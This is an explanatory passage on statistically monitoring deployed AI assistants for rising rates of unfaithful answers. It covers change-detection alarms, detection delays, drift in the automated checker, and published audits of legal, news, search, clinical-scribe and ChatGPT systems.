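A result Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 to one in 20, however long the game lasts and however often anyone looks. If the rate really is 4%, the money doubles about every 87 answers. The operator can get a confidence sequence by running such a game against every possible error rate and keeping those against which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

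A gambler who had been playing for months before the change would have almost nothing left to bet with. To avoid this, an operator can start a new $1 bet at every answer and raise an alarm when the largest bet reaches a threshold A. *E-detectors* (2022) proves that false alarms are then at least A answers apart on average. This is the CUSUM rule from the discussion of running checks, except that it tracks the money itself instead of its logarithm. The operator can also add up all the bets and raise an alarm when the total reaches A. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that the chance of a false alarm within m answers is then at most m/A. At 100 answers a day, a threshold of 365,000 would keep the chance of a false alarm over a year to at most 10%.

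### How many days until the alarm

The delay formula that Itkin applied to tokens also works for audited answers. It divides the logarithm of the run length by D, the average evidence in each item after the change. For a rise from 2% to 4%, a perfect checker and a run length of 1,000 answers, it gives

D = 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079 nats

delay ≈ ln 1,000 / 0.0079 ≈ 870 answers

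This is also the time the gambler needs to turn $1 into $1,000. The invented checker blurs the change. When the error rate doubles, its flag rate rises only from 6.5% to 8%:

D = 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.065) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.935) ≈ 0.0017 nats

delay ≈ ln 1,000 / 0.0017 ≈ 4,000 answers

| Answers checked per day | Sampling rate | Perfect checker | Invented checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9 days | 40 days |
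| 500 | 5% | 2 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 day | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 100% | 2 hours | 10 hours |

This threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate no higher than one per 1,000 answers. At 100 answers a day, that limit would allow a false alarm every ten days, which would be intolerable. With the perfect checker, however, a closer calculation puts false alarms about 200,000 answers apart, or more than five years, and the average delay at about 780 answers instead of 870. An operator who can accept one false alarm a year could therefore lower the threshold. At 100 answers a day, the alarm would then come after about six days with a perfect checker and 18 with the invented one. The formula is a rough guide at these run lengths, and it overestimates the delay.

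It is also too optimistic in assuming that the operator knows both error rates and that answers are independent. A method that has to learn the new rate from the data will take longer.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,100 perfectly checked answers to detect, or a month at 100 a day. Anthropic's routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests. If a similar fault made every affected answer of the invented assistant unfaithful, the formula gives a detection delay of about seven weeks at 100 answers a day. Anthropic's error had spread much further within four weeks.

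A perfect checker would cut the invented checker's delay by a factor of 4.6, and so would checking 460 answers a day instead of 100. Partial improvements to the checker help less:

| Checker | Answers needed | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Invented checker | 4,000 | 40 |
| Sensitivity raised from 80% to 100% | 2,660 | 27 |
| False-positive rate cut from 5% to 1% | 1,640 | 16 |
| Perfect | 870 | 9 |

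As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, false alarms matter more than missed errors. With an automated checker, though, checking more answers is usually the cheapest way to improve detection. Checking 1,000 answers a day with FaithLens, the small classifier described earlier, costs less than a dollar. Human reviewers cost more but are more accurate, and 100 careful human reviews are about as useful as 460 verdicts from the hypothetical checker.

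The alarm comes after the error rate has risen, so the operator still has to work out when the rise began. Farran's method picks the date that best separates the later observations from the earlier ones. With CUSUM, a simple estimate is the last time the sum was zero. The operator can compare the estimated date with the record of changes to the model, prompt and documents.

### Choosing which answers people read

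Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, choose answers for human review as the answers arrive. Language models first judge every answer. The method uses these judgments and the human verdicts so far to estimate how uncertain the human verdict on a new answer is, and gives uncertain answers a higher chance of review. Every answer has some chance of being reviewed, and the method weights the human verdicts to correct for the unequal chances. It then produces a confidence sequence for the average human verdict.

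In simulations with 10,000 items, Gao and colleagues compared 95% intervals at several human audit rates:

| Human audit rate | Width of the interval | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 points | 7.4 points |
| 10% | 4.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 15% | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |

The table shows ordinary intervals, computed once at the end. In runs with confidence sequences and an audit rate of 20%, the method needed 620 human labels to reach a width of 10 points, and the best competitor needed 734. In the simulations, the popular shortcut of sending people the answers on which the judge models disagree did markedly worse than choosing answers at random.

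An operator should not expect the same savings at an error rate of 2%, because the average verdict in the simulations and in all three real collections was between 0.5 and 0.62, where human verdicts vary most. For the invented assistant, even a 5% audit rate means 500 human reviews a day. The method also assumes that the true rate stays constant, so it can't detect a rise by itself. If the error rate doubled in June, a sequence that began in January would mix answers from before and after the change. The operator could start a new sequence after each release and compare it with the previous one.

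Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on prediction-powered inference to design an alarm for a rising error rate. The alarm goes off when a lower bound on the running error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a tolerance the operator sets. The tolerance prevents alarms over tiny changes that a large sample can reveal.

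### Betting on a change in the text

An operator who tracks only the error rate can miss other changes, and it is hard to know in advance what to track. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the gambler keep changing the bet. Before each new text arrives, the gambler uses the earlier texts to guess how the stream may have changed, for example that more reviews now mention a restaurant's atmosphere. The gambler wins the bet if the new text fits the guess better than a set of reference texts from before the change. Thirty reference texts were enough to keep false alarms at the intended rate.

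In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. A betting-based monitor that used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions detected the change fastest, and it often used the right question. Fixed monitors were slower, including one that was given a description of the change in advance.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on clinical notes that an AI system had drafted in a hospital's rheumatology department, using notes from 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive gamblers again outperformed the fixed monitors. However, many of the rheumatologists thought the update had improved the notes, which were now more concise and better organized. A detected change therefore doesn't mean that the text has become less faithful to its sources. For the gym, the method might raise an alarm when the assistant starts writing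 in bullet points, but fail to detect a few answers that say 30 days instead of 14. The method is most useful as a prompt to draw a fresh sample and check it against the sources.

### When the reference period is already bad

All these alarms depend on a period of normal operation for comparison, and this can go wrong. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three older models had to track budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100-turn conversations. With the whole conversation in the prompt, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even in conversations where the questions never got harder.

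Those steady conversations were meant to be the detectors' baseline, but accuracy was already falling in them, so most detectors that tracked accuracy had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Detectors that tracked other signals, such as the coherence of the reasoning, caught at most 11% of the planned increases in difficulty within 33 turns. One of these signals moved in the wrong direction, with GPT-4o mini's repeated answers to the same question becoming more alike as its accuracy fell from 61% to 8%.

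Short streams were a second problem. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary, the early collapse disappeared, but the detectors still did poorly. In simulations, a drop had to be about 50 points to have an 80% chance of being detected from a single conversation. Pooling six conversations reduced the required drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10.

The study measured reasoning rather than faithfulness to documents, and a service normally pools thousands of conversations, but the problem with the reference period applies here too. If the gym's assistant has given unfaithful answers to 4% of questions since launch, an alarm that compares this month with last month will not go off. A moving reference period can also hide a slow decline, because each month's extra errors become part of the next month's baseline. The operator can avoid both problems by testing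 against a fixed limit, such as 2%, and by having people verify the error rate in the reference period first.

### A different mix of questions

The error rate can double without any change to the assistant. In the earlier example, the 5% of questions that the document search handles badly had an error rate of 15%, against 1.3% for the rest. If a new group of customers raises the share of poorly searched questions to 20%, the overall rate becomes

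0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 1.3% ≈ 4%

The alarm is correct, because users do get twice as many unfaithful answers, but going back to an earlier version of the model won't help. To separate the two causes, the operator can also calculate the rate with the old shares of 5% and 95%. If that rate is still 2%, the increase came from a change in the questions, not in the assistant.

Many changes in the questions don't raise the error rate, so *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for an alarm that responds only to a rise in errors. Such an alarm requires at least some checked answers. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to do without them by measuring how much several predictive models disagree, which is less direct evidence of errors.

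Unusual questions can still help an operator decide when to check more answers. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tested a method that requests more labels when the inputs look different. When a harmful change showed in the inputs, methods that relied on past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as this one to detect it, and the gap grew as labels became scarcer. But the input-based method did worse when the inputs stayed the same. With labels for 0.2% of cases, it missed the change in all 500 simulated runs, while a method based on past labels missed it in two. An operator who checks more answers only when the questions look odd could therefore miss a bad model update.

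Tracking groups separately also helps detect a local fault sooner. Suppose the error rate on poorly searched questions doubles from 15% to 30%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.75%, which takes about 54 days to detect with 100 perfectly checked answers a day. Tracking the five daily answers from the affected group would detect the rise in about 19 days. In an experiment by Li with a decline in one topic, a monitor that tracked topics separately detected the decline, but one that pooled them never did. Each extra group adds a chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to rise a little.

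### A changed checker

If the company behind the checker updates it and its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6.5%, the flag rate rises from 6.5% to 8%, just as it would if the model's error rate had doubled. The operator can't tell from the flags alone which of these happened.

Li's solution is to have the current checker repeatedly recheck a fixed set of old, human-labeled answers, called anchors. A change in the assistant can't affect these answers, so if the checker's verdicts on them shift, the checker has changed. In Li's experiments, language models rated the quality of assistant responses and summaries, and the monitor rechecked one of its 200 anchors after every five new items. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and raised no alarm in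 the other ten. However, the newer judge was more lenient and the main alarm responded only to falling scores, so there was little risk of attributing the change to the assistant.

A stricter judge was a harder test because it made the assistant look worse. The monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on responses and in all 120 on summaries. For this result, Li had the monitor wait for up to 300 more items after the main alarm, in case the anchors also showed a change. The method failed when there were too few anchors. In a test with a simulated change in the judge, using 50 anchors rechecked at a quarter of the rate, the monitor wrongly identified the assistant as the cause in most runs.

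An operator who controls the checker's version can avoid much of this by running the old and new versions on the same logged answers before switching. But an unchanged checker can also become less accurate when the answers change. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges of web agents whose sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the agents' records and only 18% to 48% on the longest. Suppose an update makes the gym's assistant wordier, doubles its error rate to 4% and lowers the checker's sensitivity to 40%. The flag rate is then

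0.40 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 6.4%

which is slightly lower than before. The anchors would show nothing either, because the old answers haven't become longer. Only human reviews of current answers would reveal the rise, and at 100 a day that would take about nine days.

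## What audits of deployed systems have found

The operator of a service can draw a random sample from its own log. Outside auditors usually can't, so they put their own questions to the service and judge the replies, often without knowing which passages the model received. Outsiders audited the legal, news and search tools described below, while a hospital system and OpenAI audited tools from the inside.

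### Legal questions written in advance

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three grounded tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers put together 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick only the ones the tools got wrong. The set included 80 general legal questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asking for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 containing a false premise.

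An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citation for a correct statement. Legal experts scored every answer by hand. Another expert, who hadn't seen their scores, rated 48 of the answers and agreed with them on 85.4%.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
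|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

With 202 questions, the third column has a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides by the company's own editors and often had no answer. It hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI over all questions, but as often as Westlaw's tool when it gave a complete answer (last column, calculated from the others).

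Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long and made errors at its own rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained an error. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the difference between the two tools.

Magesh and colleagues judged the answers against the law at the time, so their audit did not measure faithfulness to sources alone. An answer that accurately repeats an overruled decision counts as an error in their audit but would pass a check against its source. Other wrong answers would fail both checks. For example, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized users' intellectual property, when the court had described a company's promise to recognize it.

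The questions weren't a sample of what lawyers ask, so a different mix could give different rates. The tools date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test.

### News questions from real searches

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. The questions came from audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

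They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, but this figure includes answers that gave no sources at all, so it is not the share of unfaithful answers. The report's counts for each assistant give these shares of answers with significant problems:

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
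| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was by far the worst at sourcing but had the fewest significant factual errors. In one answer, it quoted a satirical Radio France program as if it were serious and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the quoted material. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant problems falls from 45% to 34%, and the rate of significant sourcing problems from 31% to 18%.

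The margin of error around 45% is wider than it would be for 2,709 independent answers, because each question received about 90 answers and some questions were much harder than others. Leaving out sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The margin would be 1.9 points if all the answers were independent, but about 4.4 points if answers to the same question had a correlation of only 0.05.

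The quality check could have made the rate too low. Each broadcaster's project team reviewed every significant problem its journalists had reported, which removed false alarms but didn't find problems the journalists had missed. The test also differed from ordinary use. Users seldom ask for one broadcaster's sources, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted their blocks for the test.

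The BBC had run an earlier round, and in its own part of the data the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Some of that fall may be because the questions for the second round were set further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants tend to handle badly.

In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting these 2025 figures. For a newer project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Daily repetition can reveal answers that change from one day to the next, which a single round can't. Full Fact found many reliable answers, but also outdated figures presented as current and rules for one part of the UK presented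 as if they applied everywhere. The project covered only 22 questions, so its results are limited evidence of how the chatbots do on others.

### Correct answers with unsupported claims

Oumi, a company that sells software for building AI models, audited AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, for the *New York Times*. It measured correctness and source support separately. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi searched Google for short factual questions from SimpleQA and saved each overview with the passages it cited. GPT-5 judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's checker compared every claim with the cited passages.

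Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations. Of the 4,876 claims in these overviews, 67% were supported.

Oumi couldn't see what Gemini had read. If the model used other parts of a cited page, some claims that Oumi counted as unsupported did have support. Oumi also kept only overviews in which every citation pointed to a specific passage that Oumi could find. The Decoder reports 4,326 searches, so the 1,609 overviews cover little more than a third of them, and the rest may differ.

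A person reviewed the checker's verdicts on 25 correct overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At three claims per overview, the sample was only about 75 claims, so a true false-positive rate of 4% could still have produced no false positives.

Oumi compared Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 on 158 questions. The share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. This 14-point fall, which an audit of correctness alone would have missed, has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

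Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches and contains wrong answers. The lack of resemblance matters more for the unsupported rate, because the checker compares claims with citations and doesn't use SimpleQA's answers.

### Clinical notes checked by the doctors

A medical scribe is a system that listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record, using the conversation as its source. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 physicians in the trial used a scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of the drafts (4.7%).

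Invented information appeared in 41 drafts (11.5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points). Another 64 (18%) left out something the physician would have included. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error of any kind that posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it.

The 11.5% leaves out some unsupported claims. When the scribe misused information that came up in the visit, physicians recorded the error under a separate heading, "accidental inclusion". One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Accidental inclusions appeared in 33 drafts, though some of these contained only irrelevant details. Between 11.5% and 21% of drafts contained an unsupported claim, depending on how many of the 33 were unfaithful and how many were already counted in the 11.5%.

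The sample wasn't random. All the physicians were volunteers, and the researchers asked each to review about 20 notes from two days in the clinic. Most reviewed fewer, and the median was 11. Because the number of notes per physician ranged from 10 to 809, a heavy user's notes were much less likely to be reviewed than a light user's. Taylor and colleagues didn't weight their figures to correct for this.

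The physicians also relied on memory, reviewing the drafts a median of about four hours after the visit. They knew the patient and could spot errors that a stranger would miss, but they could also forget what someone had said. Checking drafts against a recording would avoid this, and Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing notes with transcripts in future. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of another medical group, staff also audited their own notes.

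Other researchers count errors by sentence, which gives a much lower figure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes work by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and marked 1.47% as hallucinated. If errors are independent, an eight-sentence note has an 11% chance of containing at least one hallucinated sentence, and a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance. The eight-sentence figure is about the same as the rate at Davis.

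### Real ChatGPT conversations

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them search the web. Another language model, also with web access, looked for false claims in the answers and rated each one it found as minor or major.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
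| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These figures measure factuality rather than faithfulness, because the grader compared claims with what it found on the web, not with the pages the model had read.

The middle column counts only major errors. An average gpt-5-thinking answer has 7.2 correct claims, and 4.5% of the model's claims are false, so an average answer has about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one false claim, minor or major. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but it could still be several times 4.8%.

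To validate the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims it had extracted. They agreed with it on 75%, and OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more of the real errors than the people did. This is weaker support than it sounds, partly because the claims tested were probably not typical of gpt-5-thinking's answers and included many more doubtful ones. The grader called only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims false. For people to disagree with it on 25% of such claims, they would have to call at least 20.5% false, which doesn't fit with the grader finding more errors than they did. OpenAI gives neither the number of claims in this test nor margins of error for the main results. The test also couldn't reveal false claims that the grader had failed to extract.

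### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate a new model's error rate on real traffic before anyone uses it. OpenAI calls it deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of past conversations with the current model, GPT-5.5.
2. Delete the assistant's last answer in each and have the new model write another.
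3. Have an automated labeler flag the new answers that break a rule.
4. Do the same with the current model, and compare the two rates.

OpenAI used this method to look for disallowed content, such as harassment, and estimated that 8.6 in 100,000 of the new model's turns would break the harassment policy. Estimating a rate that low to within half its value takes about 180,000 conversations. The labeler also has to be extremely accurate, because wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce ten false alarms per 100,000, more than the whole estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behavior.

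To test the simulation, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with the rates in its real traffic. They typically differed by a factor of 1.2. Comparing the new model's simulation with the current model's, instead of with real traffic, cancels errors that both simulations share. Only two categories changed significantly. Violations involving sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at a 10% threshold without adjusting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

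An operator could also replay conversations to test faithfulness, and would need far fewer of them because unfaithful answers are much more common. Suppose the invented assistant's new model would raise the error rate from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the operator would need about 1,140 answers from each model with a perfect checker, or about 4,700 with the invented checker. The assistant receives that many questions in half a day, whereas daily samples of 100 after launch would take 40 days.

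The operator would have to give the new model the same passages that the old one received, which requires a log of their full text. Reusing the passages tests the model alone. If the new model writes its own search queries, the operator also has to rerun the searches on a copy of the documents as they were on the date of each conversation.

The checker's error rates may also differ between the two models, as in the earlier example of an update that made answers longer. People therefore need to review a random sample of answers from both models.

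Replaying only the last answer also leaves the old model's earlier answers in the conversation. The new model may repeat mistakes from those answers, and the replay can't show how its own mistakes would build up over several turns, as in HALLUHARD. OpenAI excluded users who hadn't allowed it to use their data for improving models, as well as conversations with images or other media, and the excluded conversations may differ from the rest. Replays also can't reveal faults that begin after launch, such as a routing error or an outdated document.

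### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Source | What it sampled | What counted as an error | Who or what checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 202 prepared questions for each legal tool | False statement or misused citation | Legal experts | 17% to 33% of answers |
| EBU and BBC | 2,709 answers to 30 news questions | Significant problem of any kind | Journalists | 45% of answers |
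| Webb | 1,609 search overviews | Claim without support in the cited passages | Oumi's checker | 33% of claims |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 clinical notes | Invented information | The patients' physicians | 11.5% of notes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | False claim | Language model with web access | 4.5% of claims (gpt-5-thinking) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Real conversations with a new last answer | Harassment | Automated labeler | 0.0086% of turns |

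The fourfold difference in error rates between news assistants and medical scribes in this table is partly due to what each audit counted as an error. The journalists counted missing context and missing sources, while the 11.5% for clinical notes covers only invented information. If Taylor and colleagues had included omissions, their rate would have been at least 18%.

The error rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the definition of an error. The 1,609 overviews have an error rate of 9% if only wrong answers to the question count, 33% if each unsupported claim counts once, and 61% if an overview fails for a wrong answer or any unsupported claim. Vectara's leaderboard uses another measure, the share of summaries that score below a threshold.

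SimpleQA also uses deliberately challenging questions, while many ChatGPT prompts are easy. That difference alone could account for much of the gap between Webb's 33% of claims and OpenAI's 4.5%. In addition, Webb's figure measures whether the cited passages support a claim, while OpenAI's measures whether the claim is true.

None of these rates is corrected for the checkers' mistakes in the way described earlier. A grader that wrongly rejected 4% of true claims would account for most of gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% but only a small part of the 33% in Webb's audit.

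Comparing systems within one audit is safer because the questions, the definition and the checkers stay the same. The legal audit is good evidence that Westlaw's tool gave more hallucinated answers than Lexis+ AI in spring 2024, and OpenAI's figures make it likely that gpt-5-thinking made fewer false claims than o3. Even within one audit, the checker may treat two systems differently, as happened when language models judged successive versions of coding agents.
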